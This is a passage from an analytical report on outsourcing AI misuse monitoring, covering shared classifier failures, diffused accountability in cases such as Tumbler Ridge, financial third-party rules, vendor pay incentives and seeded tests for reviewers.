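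This harm can occur without a breakdown or sudden change, so the result matters for vendors. The mechanism does not carry over, though, because AI developers don't compete to pick from a fixed pool of users. The size of firms' losses in the hiring case is also open to dispute. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

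### Wrong flags that follow a person

The same arithmetic applies to honest applicants. If four developers each refuse 1 percent of them by mistake, all four will refuse one in 100 million if their errors are independent, but one in 100 if they share the same faulty check.

Kim and colleagues simulated something similar with real CVs. Twenty firms hiring for the same job each used a randomly chosen language model to select the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20 percent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 percent if the firms had selected at random. Some of the rejected applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. But if all 20 firms had used the same model, they would have picked the same quarter and rejected everyone else.

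Two finance cases show how this affects people. The American credit bureau TransUnion sold a product that compared names with a Treasury Department list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2021), TransUnion added a "potential match" alert to the credit files of people whose names matched. In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit because of the alert. His name was similar but not identical to one on the list, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021).

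The resulting lawsuit covered 8,185 people with such alerts. TransUnion had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses but had not sent the other 6,332 files to anyone, according to JD Supra. A jury awarded $60 million, which an appeals court cut to $40 million. The Supreme Court then overturned the award and held that only the 1,853 had suffered a concrete harm. So a wrong label can sit unnoticed in a vendor's database until a client asks about that person, and may then quickly reach several clients.

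In 2014, HSBC wrote to Finsbury Park Mosque in London that the mosque fell outside its "risk appetite" and that it would close the account. Numerous other banks then turned the mosque away, according to Brett Wilson Media Law Blog (2017). The subscription database World-Check had listed the mosque under terrorism without the mosque's knowledge. Middle East Eye reported that one of its journalists uncovered the listing in 2015, and that 49 of the world's 50 biggest banks used World-Check.

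The mosque sued for libel in 2016. World-Check's owner, Thomson Reuters, admitted that the category was wrong because the mosque had been run lawfully since 2005 (Inforrm, 2017). The company apologised and paid £10,000 in damages plus legal costs (The Baron, *Thomson Reuters agrees to pay damages to mosque over false 'terrorism' allegation*, 2017).

HSBC never gave the listing as its reason, so the link between the listing and each bank's refusal is an inference, though a strong one. The banks may all have relied on the same entry, but to an outsider their refusals would have looked like several banks independently reaching the same view of the mosque.

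These cases apply most directly to identity and fraud checks. If OpenAI and Anthropic both used Persona's watchlist check, one wrong match could shut a person out of both services. Errors in reviewing flagged conversations are less likely to spread this way, because review contractors generally cannot combine different clients' records. Threat intelligence feeds fall between the two, because one outdated entry can reach every subscriber.

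### An update that reaches every client

A shared failure can also be an outage. CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its clients' computers. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, it released a routine update meant to gather data on possible new attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update made Windows computers crash and restart repeatedly. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*.

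By then the update had crashed about 8.5 million devices. That was less than 1 percent of all Windows devices, by a Microsoft estimate quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but enough to disrupt hospitals and airlines. About 99 percent of the affected software was back online by July 29, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). CrowdStrike had a tool that checked updates before release, but SecurityWeek reports that the inputs the tool checked did not match those the software on clients' computers received, and that there was no test for the problem.

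A failure at most classifier vendors would not crash clients' computers, because clients call the classifiers over the internet. It would look more like the failure at npm, with a service either stopping or continuing unchecked. A faulty update would still spread quickly, because clients that always use a vendor's latest model would all receive it at once.

A bad classifier update could also go unnoticed for much longer than a crash. Suppose an update raised the miss rate of the classifier in the earlier example from 5 to 50 percent. The classifier would catch 500 cases of misuse a day instead of 950, but it would still wrongly flag about 100,000 harmless conversations, so the review queue would shrink by less than half a percent. Every client would start missing nearly half of the misuse it used to catch on the same day, so a client that compared its results with those of the vendor's other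 clients would see nothing unusual.

Clients could limit this risk by switching to a new version on different days, so that those still on the old one could run the same conversations through both. They would need to know which version they were using, which can be difficult. Yang asked for one version of Claude Opus and got an older one in 50 of 112 batches. In 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was a field in each call's record that named the model used.

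## Who answers when outsourced monitoring fails

If a vendor's update quietly halves the misuse a shared classifier catches, the vendor can say that its clients chose to use the latest version, and each client can say that the vendor made the change. Both would be right, but neither answer would help someone who lost money to a scam the classifier missed. Accountability can be diffused like this even when everyone is honest, because dividing the work can leave some tasks that nobody was hired to do.

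### The problem of many hands

Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, described this difficulty in governments and called it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought both responses distort what responsibility means.

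Thompson (2014) gives a more precise test in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*. Under this test, people are responsible for an outcome if their acts or omissions helped cause it and they did not act under compulsion or in ignorance. Each condition suggests an excuse for someone in a large organisation, who can say that their part was tiny, that they followed instructions or that they did not know.

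Thompson weakens these excuses by describing the failure more narrowly. Perhaps nobody can be blamed for a whole oil spill, but particular people may have skipped the usual precautions when drilling the well. Thompson also rejects ignorance as an excuse for faults so common that any competent official should have expected them.

Even then, the harm may far exceed what any individual did wrong. Thompson therefore proposes naming people in advance to monitor how the organisation is set up and correct its defects, so that if it fails again, it is clear who was responsible for preventing the failure.

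The 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, in which an explosion on a drilling rig killed 11 workers, shows the need for such overseers. A national commission traced the blowout to identifiable mistakes by three companies, BP, Halliburton and Transocean. Several government agencies shared oversight, none had overall authority, and the main regulator was also responsible for promoting drilling. An AI developer creates a similar conflict if the manager who must keep review costs down is also the only person checking the reviewers' accuracy.

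Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extended the argument to machine learning, where companies build systems from other companies' models, data and tools. The paper also describes how developers can use statistical error as an excuse. If they expect a skin cancer detector to be 94 percent accurate, they can dismiss each wrong diagnosis as one of the expected mistakes. A vendor that advertises a 5 percent miss rate can do the same with every scam its classifier misses.

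### One missed scam and three good excuses

Suppose a developer buys a classifier from one vendor and human review from another. The classifier scores one of the swindler's payment reminders just high enough to send it to the review queue. As in the earlier example, the message counts as harmless under the guidelines, so the reviewer closes the case and the review vendor's quality team agrees. The next day, a recipient of the message loses $3,000.

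| Company | What it can truthfully say | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier vendor | Its classifier flagged the message, and it never claimed to detect scams | It knew that clients were using the classifier to look for fraud |
| Review contractor | Its reviewer followed the guidelines, and the quality check confirmed the decision | Its reviewers had seen ten such reminders that week |
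| Developer | It forbids fraud, screens every conversation and has people review every flag | It wrote the guidelines and decided how much of each conversation reviewers see |

Thompson's narrower description helps here because, although many things contributed to the scam, few people could have arranged for someone to compare this reminder with the other thirty-nine. The developer could have, because it holds the account history and decides what reviewers see. Guidelines often fail this way, so the developer can't easily plead ignorance. The contractor shares the blame if a supervisor heard about the ten reminders and did not pass that on.

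The victim, however, has no practical way to raise any of this, because they are not a party to either contract and probably do not know that a chatbot wrote the message. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who argues that accountability requires somebody who can demand an explanation, judge it and possibly impose a penalty.

An investigator may blame the wrong company because some mistakes leave better records than others. In the earlier example of a chatbot with 1,000 cases of misuse a day, the classifier missed 50 and flagged the other 950. Reviewers who misjudge one flag in ten would dismiss 95 of those, so 145 cases would get through. The review log would contain a decision for each of the 95 but nothing about the 50, which never entered the queue. An investigator who used only that log would blame the contractor for every miss, although about a third happened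 before review.

The classifier vendor is not responsible for all 50 of those misses either. At the lowest of the three thresholds in the earlier table, the classifier would have missed only 20. The other 30 result from the developer's choice of a higher threshold, which avoided 400,000 false flags a day. To assign blame fairly, the developer would need to keep the scores of unflagged conversations and have people review a sample of those conversations.

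Persona, an identity verification company, described such a division after researchers found its exposed test files. It told Malwarebytes that it only processes data and that its customers control how it handles and deletes that data. European data protection law similarly distinguishes between a controller, which makes the decisions, and a processor, which carries them out. Under that division, a client that chooses to keep passport photos for three years is responsible for that choice.

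Dividing responsibility between companies is less helpful when a check gives the wrong answer. A false match with a watchlist could come from an outdated list, from Persona's matching software or from a client that set the match threshold too low. The rejected user sees only the result and cannot tell which company to ask for a correction.

### The rule that banks follow

Financial regulators hold firms responsible for work they outsource. Under the *Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Relationships*, which the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued in 2023, a bank must meet the same legal requirements when it uses an outside company as when it does the work itself. DORA, an EU regulation, also covers critical suppliers, but it likewise leaves financial firms fully responsible when they buy technology services.

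Under the American guidance, a good contract should also set out each side's duties, give the bank a right to audit the vendor and relevant subcontractors, and specify which company answers customers' complaints. The vendor should give notice of data breaches, mergers and new subcontractors. Any cap on the vendor's liability should bear some proportion to what the bank could lose. If a vendor refuses acceptable terms, the bank can look for another or do the work itself. Banks with little bargaining power may do better by negotiating as a group, and small AI developers could try the same.

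US banking regulators' guidance on third-party risk management is not legally binding and adds no new requirements, according to National Law Review. Its force comes from existing laws. The regulators can take enforcement action over violations by a bank or by the company it hired, according to Winston & Strawn's *US Federal Banking Regulators Release Final Interagency Guidance on Third-Party Risk Management*.

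A bank stays responsible for monitoring that it outsources. The main obstacle to copying this rule for AI is that developers often have no legal duty comparable to a bank's. A law that said only that responsibility stays with the developer would change little unless another law specified what the developer must do.

In September 2026, American banking agencies proposed a shorter replacement for their 2023 guidance on third-party risk management, which they consider too detailed. Banks would still be liable for what their providers do when carrying out regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the public can comment until December 16. The Federal Reserve has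 also proposed a separate guide for small community banks.

American banks that let financial technology companies offer accounts through them show how the rule works in practice. In June 2024 the Federal Reserve ordered one of them, Evolve Bank & Trust, to fix weaknesses in its controls against money laundering and in how it managed these partnerships. The regulator could act against the bank without working out which partner had caused each problem. But the rule had not prevented the weaknesses, which the regulator's examiners found in 2023, when the partnerships were already running.

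Responsibility was harder to establish when Synapse, which connected Evolve and other banks to financial apps, went bankrupt in 2024. Its records of customers' money did not match the banks' records, and the court-appointed trustee estimated that between $65 million and $96 million was missing. Synapse and the banks blamed one another while customers waited for their savings. An AI developer would make the equivalent mistake by letting a review contractor hold the only record of who dismissed which conversation and why.

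### Who reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account

The shooting at Tumbler Ridge in February 2026 is the best-documented case in which people reviewed a chatbot user's account and did not alert the police. OpenAI had banned the attacker's account in June 2025. She killed eight people before taking her own life.

The available evidence suggests that OpenAI's own employees reviewed the account. OpenAI said it had found the account through "automated tools and human investigations", according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026). CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) quotes a company blog post saying that OpenAI's general practice is to have a small team trained on its usage policies review the conversations of users who may be planning to harm others. British Columbia's attorney general, Niki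 Sharma, described an internal review by OpenAI employees. Neither Sharma nor OpenAI mentioned a vendor in these statements.

The reviewers' recommendation is in dispute. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* that British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco in September 2026, alleging that the review team had advised referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders had refused. No court has tested the allegation.

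The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to a summary in Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* (2026). Edelson has an interest in the story because it is a law firm that has sued OpenAI over other deaths and was looking for clients when it published the summary. OpenAI confirmed that staff had considered a referral.

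OpenAI still says the account showed no credible and imminent planning, which is its threshold for a referral. The company also argued that sending police to young people's homes too often could distress them.

If British Columbia is right, detection and review both worked, and the leaders who overruled the reviewers are responsible for the decision. If OpenAI is right, the reviewers applied the threshold as written, and the people to question are those who wrote it. Either way, the answer to Thompson's narrower question is a short list of people inside one company, so the case also shows that many hands can cause trouble without outsourcing.

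After the ban, the attacker opened a second ChatGPT account, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. OpenAI has since promised to get better at detecting people who evade its safeguards. Fraud and identity vendors sell tools for spotting accounts opened to evade a ban, but nothing published about the case connects any of them to the failure to keep her off ChatGPT.

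### Who could demand an answer

OpenAI contacted the police after the attack, according to *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026). Cheng and Jones reported for Reuters that Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, then summoned company officials to Ottawa and demanded new safety measures. By September, new claims from survivors and others had raised the total against OpenAI and Sam Altman to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*.

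Some people are entitled to demand an explanation but lack evidence. OpenAI refused British Columbia's request for the attacker's chat history, and the public still does not know what the conversations contained.

The two sides also disagree about which court should hear the matter. OpenAI asked the American court to dismiss dozens of the victims' claims, arguing that the witnesses and records are largely in British Columbia. The province sued in California because that is where OpenAI decided not to report the account. If a contractor in the Philippines had reviewed the account, some of the witnesses and records might have been in a third country. The American banking guidance advises banks to specify which country's law applies in their contracts with foreign companies they hire, but such a clause would not bind a victim's family.

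### Why the decision to report is hard to delegate

A contractor can apply a threshold for calling the police, but choosing one means weighing harms to people the contractor never deals with. Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with violent messages, and that five of the users will attack somebody. Under a strict rule, reviewers refer only users who name a target, a weapon and a date, and the police get 50 names, including one attacker. Under a looser rule, reviewers refer every user who worries them, and the police get 1,000 names, including four attackers.

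The looser rule would catch three more attackers than the strict one, but it would also send the police to 947 more people who were never going to hurt anyone. A contractor with a time target has no good basis for choosing between them, and neither group can hold it to account. The developer at least answers to its users, and it can learn how its past referrals turned out if the police tell it.

Contractors may not know that a user has a second account. Giving them the user's whole history would help them judge the case but would increase the damage from any leak.

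Elliot Taylor, whose firm ThroughLine might one day alert authorities itself, told Reuters that designing any such feature would require considering whether an alert could make a person's behaviour worse. Taylor also warned that if a chatbot ends the conversation with somebody in crisis, nobody knows what happened and the person may still have no support. A developer that bans a worrying user without doing anything else takes the same risk.

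Contractors can still gather facts and escalate cases, provided that the developer also checks a sample of the cases they close.

### What the AI laws add

Laws on advanced AI mostly concern catastrophes, so they don't cover many failures of outsourced monitoring. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and covers only certain kinds of event, such as help with a biological weapon. A scam or a shooting by a single user would rarely count. The law also prohibits retaliation against employees who manage the most serious risks and raise concerns, but a reviewer employed by a vendor probably would not qualify.

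The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers sign voluntarily, comes closer to Thompson's remedy. Signatories agree to define who in the company oversees the most serious risks, who manages them and who independently checks that work. Those people could also be made answerable for vendors, but the code focuses on large-scale risks. Neither SB 53 nor the code requires a developer to tell the police about a dangerous user.

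### Whether a contract makes duties clearer

One advantage of outsourcing is that a company has to write down at least part of what it expects from a vendor, whereas its own employees can work for years on habits and unwritten understandings. A contract could require a reviewer who sees a threat against a real person to phone the developer's duty manager within 15 minutes. It could also require the manager to decide within an hour whether to contact the police and to record the reason. If something went wrong, an investigator could quickly find out whether the reviewer never phoned or the manager decided against contacting the police.

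OpenAI's data processing addendum, which took effect in January 2026, shows that a contract can make clear who is responsible for a vendor's failures. OpenAI promises its business customers that it will hold each sub-processor to comparable obligations and that it remains liable for a sub-processor's acts as if they were its own, up to the liability limits in the main agreement. Customers have 30 days to object to a new sub-processor. If a contractor leaked a business customer's conversations, the customer would know to pursue OpenAI.

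But the addendum covers personal data, which privacy law requires companies to protect. It does not help someone outside the agreement who loses money because a contractor wrongly closed a fraud case. Companies tend to write careful clauses about failures that the law or a customer can punish, and missed misuse is seldom one of them. A developer could also write the same 15-minute rule for its own employees, since most of the benefit comes from writing the duty down. Outsourcing only makes that step harder to skip.

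Courts may also disregard a contract that tries to put all responsibility on the vendor. Facebook moderators in Nairobi who worked for Sama, a contractor, sued both Sama and Meta over their treatment and the loss of their jobs. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it is a foreign company and did not employ the moderators. In a 2023 interim ruling, a Kenyan judge called Meta the moderators' principal employer, and in September 2024 the Court of Appeal held that the cases against Meta could proceed.

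Those rulings decided whether Meta had to face the claims in Kenya, not whether it had wronged anyone. They also concern a client's duties to the people doing the work. Someone harmed by a scam that a reviewer missed would have a harder case, because they would first have to show that the developer owed them any protection.

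## How vendors are paid and how their work is checked

People harmed by misuse that a vendor missed can rarely hold the vendor accountable. How carefully the vendor looks therefore depends mostly on what the developer pays for and checks. AI developers do not publish these terms, so the evidence comes from economic theory and from other kinds of paid checking.

### What each way of paying rewards

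In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, a model of a worker who divides attention among several tasks. If the employer can measure only one task and pays for results on it, the worker neglects the others, and a larger bonus makes the neglect worse. A fixed wage can therefore work better than a bonus, even when the employer measures that one task perfectly. The result assumes that the tasks compete for the same attention and that people do some useful work without a bonus. Both assumptions seem reasonable for reviewers.

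Suppose a vendor pays reviewers 30 cents per decision and each decision takes two minutes. A reviewer who spends five minutes telling a supervisor about ten suspiciously similar payment reminders loses 75 cents. A reviewer on an hourly wage with no time target would lose nothing. But a vendor that bills by the hour earns more when its staff work slowly.

| What the developer pays for | What the vendor gains by doing | What may suffer |
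|---|---|---|
| Each decision | Working fast | Long conversations and reports of new scams |
| Each hour | Taking time | Speed |
| Each confirmed violation | Searching hard | Innocent users in doubtful cases |
| Agreement with the guidelines | Following them literally | Cases where the guidelines are wrong |
| Each message that a classifier scores | Handling more traffic | Accuracy, which does not change the bill |

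Holmström and Milgrom also suggested dividing jobs by how easily the employer can measure them. A vendor could pay some reviewers per decision to handle routine flags and pay others a salary to look for patterns.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) compares contractors with government employees, using prisons as its main example. In its model, whoever runs a service can look for ways to improve it and ways to cut its cost, and some cost cuts reduce quality in ways the contract doesn't cover. A contractor keeps the savings and needs nobody's permission, while a government employee needs approval and gets little of the benefit. The contractor therefore works harder at both improvements and savings, but tends to cut costs too far.

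The model gives a stronger argument against outsourcing some parts of misuse monitoring than others. A developer can specify hash matching almost completely by naming the lists and the cut-off, so a vendor has little room to save money at the client's expense. For human review, a contract can specify response times and languages, but not how much thought reviewers give to what they read. A vendor could replace experienced reviewers with new ones and still meet every written term. Because the contract leaves such choices to the vendor, it can also develop a better reviewing tool without waiting for a client's approval, which is an advantage if clients can recognise the improvement and pay for it.

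### How large a penalty has to be

A developer can discourage careless work by rechecking some decisions and charging the vendor for errors. Suppose a careful review costs the vendor 20 cents more than a hasty one and prevents 5 errors per 100 items. If the developer rechecks a share c of the items and charges a penalty P for each error it finds, careful work pays when

c × 0.05 × P ≥ $0.20

Careful work costs $4 for each error it prevents, so the penalty has to be at least $4 if the developer rechecks every item, $20 if it rechecks 20 percent, and $200 if it rechecks 2 percent.

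A vendor that handles 100,000 items a month would save $20,000 by hurrying. If the developer rechecked 2 percent of the items, it would find 100 extra errors and would have to charge $200 for each to cancel the saving. Few vendors would accept that penalty on a review that costs well under a dollar, especially when reasonable people disagree about many cases. Checking more items allows a smaller penalty but costs more. If each recheck costs $1, rechecking 2 percent adds 2 cents to the average cost per item, and rechecking 20 percent adds 20 cents, as much as the vendor saves per item by hurrying.

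Careful review is harder to encourage when misuse is rare. In the earlier example of an unfiltered review queue, a reviewer who marked everything harmless would make only about one error per 100 items. If careful reading still costs 20 cents more per item and the developer rechecks 2 percent of items, the penalty for each error caught has to reach about $1,000 to make careful reading worthwhile.

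### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best causal evidence on how pay affects the honesty of checks comes from *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). It reports a two-year randomised experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India, covering 473 industrial plants.

Gujarat requires plants with high pollution potential to have private auditors measure their emissions three times a year and report to the regulator. Under the normal system, each plant chooses and pays its own auditor. The regulator can disqualify auditors who file false reports, and no firm may audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

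The researchers selected about half the plants at random, randomly assigned each one an auditor, and paid the auditor 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so the plant could neither choose a lenient auditor nor withhold payment. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

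Under the old terms, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit for airborne particles, and 73 percent only just within it. When engineers repeated the measurements, 59 percent of plants were over the limit. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The new terms cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly at the plants with the new terms, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors.

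The plants also polluted less. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest plants released less water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saves its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so an honest report posed less risk to plants slightly over the limit.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose sharply at the treated plants just as the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. They doubt that higher pay would have worked alone, since an unchecked auditor could have taken the money without reporting more accurately. The bonus was modest, with a gap between the best and worst pay of less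 than two-fifths of the average fee. This fits the penalty calculation, because frequent rechecking lets a small difference in pay matter.

The auditors in Gujarat had a stronger conflict of interest than misuse reviewers do, because they judged the companies that paid them. A review contractor judges the developer's users, and a developer usually wants to know which users are scammers. The conflict is much closer to the one in Gujarat when a developer pays an outside firm to report how much misuse its own safeguards miss, because the developer then has a reason to prefer a low number.

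A second reviewer can read exactly the same conversation as the first, whereas a factory's emissions may change between visits. But engineers can measure emissions with a meter, while two competent reviewers may disagree about whether a story about a poisoning is fiction. A developer could more easily copy the use of checkers who have no stake in the result. The colleges that sent engineers to repeat the readings could not compete for the audits they were checking, while the quality team that rechecks a reviewer's decisions often works for the same vendor.

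### When clients can shop around

Evidence from credit ratings suggests that competition doesn't necessarily make vendors more careful, even though clients can leave a careless one. Companies that sell bonds generally pay the agencies that rate them, and for decades Moody's and S&P dominated the business. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, became a serious rival, Moody's and S&P's ratings rose, followed the bonds' market yields less closely and became worse at predicting default.

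The decline coincided with Fitch's growth, though that does not prove Fitch caused it. But a company that can take its business to another agency has more power to get a favorable rating. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a remark that ratings quality has "surprisingly few friends", because issuers want high ratings and investors do not want downgrades. Strobl and Xia, in a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that issuers paid and another that investors paid. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

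AI developers have no direct reason to want wrong answers from a classifier they buy, because it doesn't rate the developers themselves. Competition among vendors should improve price and speed. But developers hear about false flags sooner than about misses, so a vendor with a higher threshold for flagging content may win the contract even if it misses twice as many scams.

A developer can sometimes tell from a vendor's price that careful work is impossible. A reviewer who takes two minutes per conversation gets through 30 an hour. If the vendor charges ten cents for each, it earns $3 an hour, which has to cover the reviewer's wage, the supervisor, the office and the vendor's profit. For difficult cases that take ten minutes, it earns 60 cents an hour. A developer that accepts such a quote can expect reviewers to skim the conversations or paste them into a chatbot.

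### The Delve affair

Before sending users' conversations to a vendor, a developer may ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the vendor's security controls. The vendor pays for that opinion, much as the plants in Gujarat paid for their audits. In 2026 the startup Delve, which sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, faced allegations that many of the reports were worthless.

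The main accuser, the anonymous DeepDelver (2026), claims in *Delve* to work for a former client and to have analysed hundreds of draft audit reports that Delve had left publicly accessible. According to the article, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports contained the same sentence about security software. For 259 of these reports, auditors had to test whether controls worked over a period of time, and all 259 gave the same test results. The article also alleges that some drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the client had described its own systems, and that audit firms then signed the reports without real checks.

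Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* denies this. The company says it issues no audit reports. It says it gives auditors access to the client's evidence and provides a draft, and independent licensed auditors then test the controls and issue the final report. Delve says overlapping language is normal because many clients adopt the same standard controls and it uses templates supplied by auditors.

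The figure of 493 out of 494 is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears, since both sides agree that Delve used templates. The identical test results are harder to explain. All 259 drafts stated, for example, that the client had lost no customers during the period under review. Suppose each company independently had a 95 percent chance of that. The chance that all 259 did would be

0.95²⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0000017

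or about one in 600,000. It is very unlikely that anyone had checked this for each client before writing the drafts. But the documents were drafts, so auditors could in principle have done the testing afterwards and corrected them. Whether they did is the central question, and the shared wording cannot answer it.

As in Gujarat, Delve's price also seems too low for the work, although the figure comes only from its accuser, DeepDelver. DeepDelver says that Delve's quote fell from $15,000 to $6,000, and that the lower price included a second certification and 200 hours of penetration testing, in which testers try to break into the client's systems. Even if the whole fee went to the testers, they would earn $30 an hour, with nothing left for either audit.

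Clients including Lovable and Wispr Flow soon announced that they were leaving Delve for rivals, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. On April 3, Delve's founders described the reports about the company as "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", The Tech (2026) reported. Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public portfolio. Insight Partners, another investor, deleted posts about its investment and then restored the main one, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has ‘parted ways’ with Y Combinator*.

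Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, then apologised for gaps in the company's operations during its rapid growth and offered all customers free new audits from a new network of auditors, according to Infinity Compliance. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that a class action followed. No court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations, and Delve's loss of an investor and offer of new audits do not prove them.

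In *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, the accountant Oliver also declines to judge Delve, but compares the allegations with the case of BF Borgers. American regulators did charge that audit firm with fabricating audit documents, which affected more than 1,500 filings. Inspectors had found deficiencies in 29 of the 30 Borgers audits they examined, but the firm faced little punishment for years, so the expected penalty stayed low and the inspections achieved little.

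Whether or not the allegations are true, a certificate that the vendor paid for is weak evidence unless the developer reads the report, finds out who carried out the tests and asks which evidence the testers examined. Even a perfect SOC 2 report covers how a vendor protects data and keeps its service running, not how much misuse the vendor misses.

### Pressure inside the developer

In-house teams would also face pressure to find little misuse. A trust and safety manager who reports more misuse may have to ask for a larger budget, delay a product or explain why the company is banning paying customers. British Columbia's lawsuit over the Tumbler Ridge shooting alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled their own reviewers, which OpenAI disputes.

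Credit ratings offer some evidence of how commercial pressure affects judgement within one company. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single rating agency that judged the same kind of complex debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team that dealt with business, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams were in-house, so the difference probably came from how involved each was in sales. A developer could similarly have its misuse team report to someone who isn't responsible for growth.

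A vendor may sometimes find it easier than an employee to give a developer bad news. If a vendor has forty clients of equal size, losing one costs it 2.5 percent of its income, while a dismissed employee loses a whole salary. The vendor loses this advantage if one developer provides half its income. A vendor that wants a larger contract also has a reason to be agreeable.

Terms like those used in Gujarat could protect outside checkers' independence. Several developers could pay into a common fund, which would hire firms to recheck samples of each developer's decisions and assign the firms to developers at random. Developers could not then drop a checker for finding too many errors. Duflo and colleagues note that longer assignments may work better where auditors need time to learn a client's books, and checkers would also need time to learn each developer's guidelines. The scheme would let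 more outsiders read users' conversations, so it suits small rechecks better than the whole review queue.

### Seeded tests

A seeded test is a case with a known right answer that the developer secretly adds to a vendor's workload. For the bank scam, the developer might write a new payment reminder, attach a realistic account history and add it to the review queue. If the reviewer marks it harmless, the developer records a miss. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by Rahman that recommends the same approach, where an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the person watching reports it.

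Seeded tests greatly reduce the penalty needed to make reading worthwhile. In the unfiltered queue, random rechecks mostly landed on harmless conversations, so the penalty had to be about $1,000. If 2 percent of the items are seeded cases of misuse, a reviewer who marks everything harmless misses all of them. A penalty of $10 per missed test then cancels the 20 cents saved by not reading each item, as long as the reviewer can't tell the tests from real cases.

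The developer also needs enough tests. If the vendor's true miss rate on such cases is p, the chance that it misses none of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that would still produce a perfect score at least 5 percent of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for large n is about p = 3/n. A vendor that misses none of 300 tests therefore has a miss rate below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. Sixty perfect tests show only that it is below about 5 percent, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent takes 3,000.

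Each miss raises the number of tests the developer needs to show a miss rate below 1 percent, to about 470 if the vendor misses one and about 630 if it misses two. Repeating the test can also mislead. A vendor with a true miss rate of 1 percent has about a 5 percent chance of a perfect score on 300 tests. If the developer runs the test monthly, that vendor has a 46 percent chance of at least one perfect month in a year. Buyers should ask for every month's results, not only the best.

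Samples this large are easier to collect from classifiers than from human reviewers. A developer can send a classifier 3,000 tests in minutes, but a reviewer who handles 180 items a day, 2 percent of them tests, would need 83 working days to complete 300 tests. A developer can therefore measure a vendor's whole team much sooner than it can measure one person. All 300 tests must also cover the same kind of harm in the same language, so the same assurance for six kinds of harm in ten languages requires 18,000 tests.

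The test cases in a vendor's workload also need to include difficult harmless ones, such as a genuine reminder from a bank. Otherwise, a vendor could get a perfect score by marking everything as a violation. Showing that a classifier wrongly flags fewer than one harmless conversation in 10,000 requires testing it on 30,000 harmless conversations without an error, which is practical for software but not for human reviewers.

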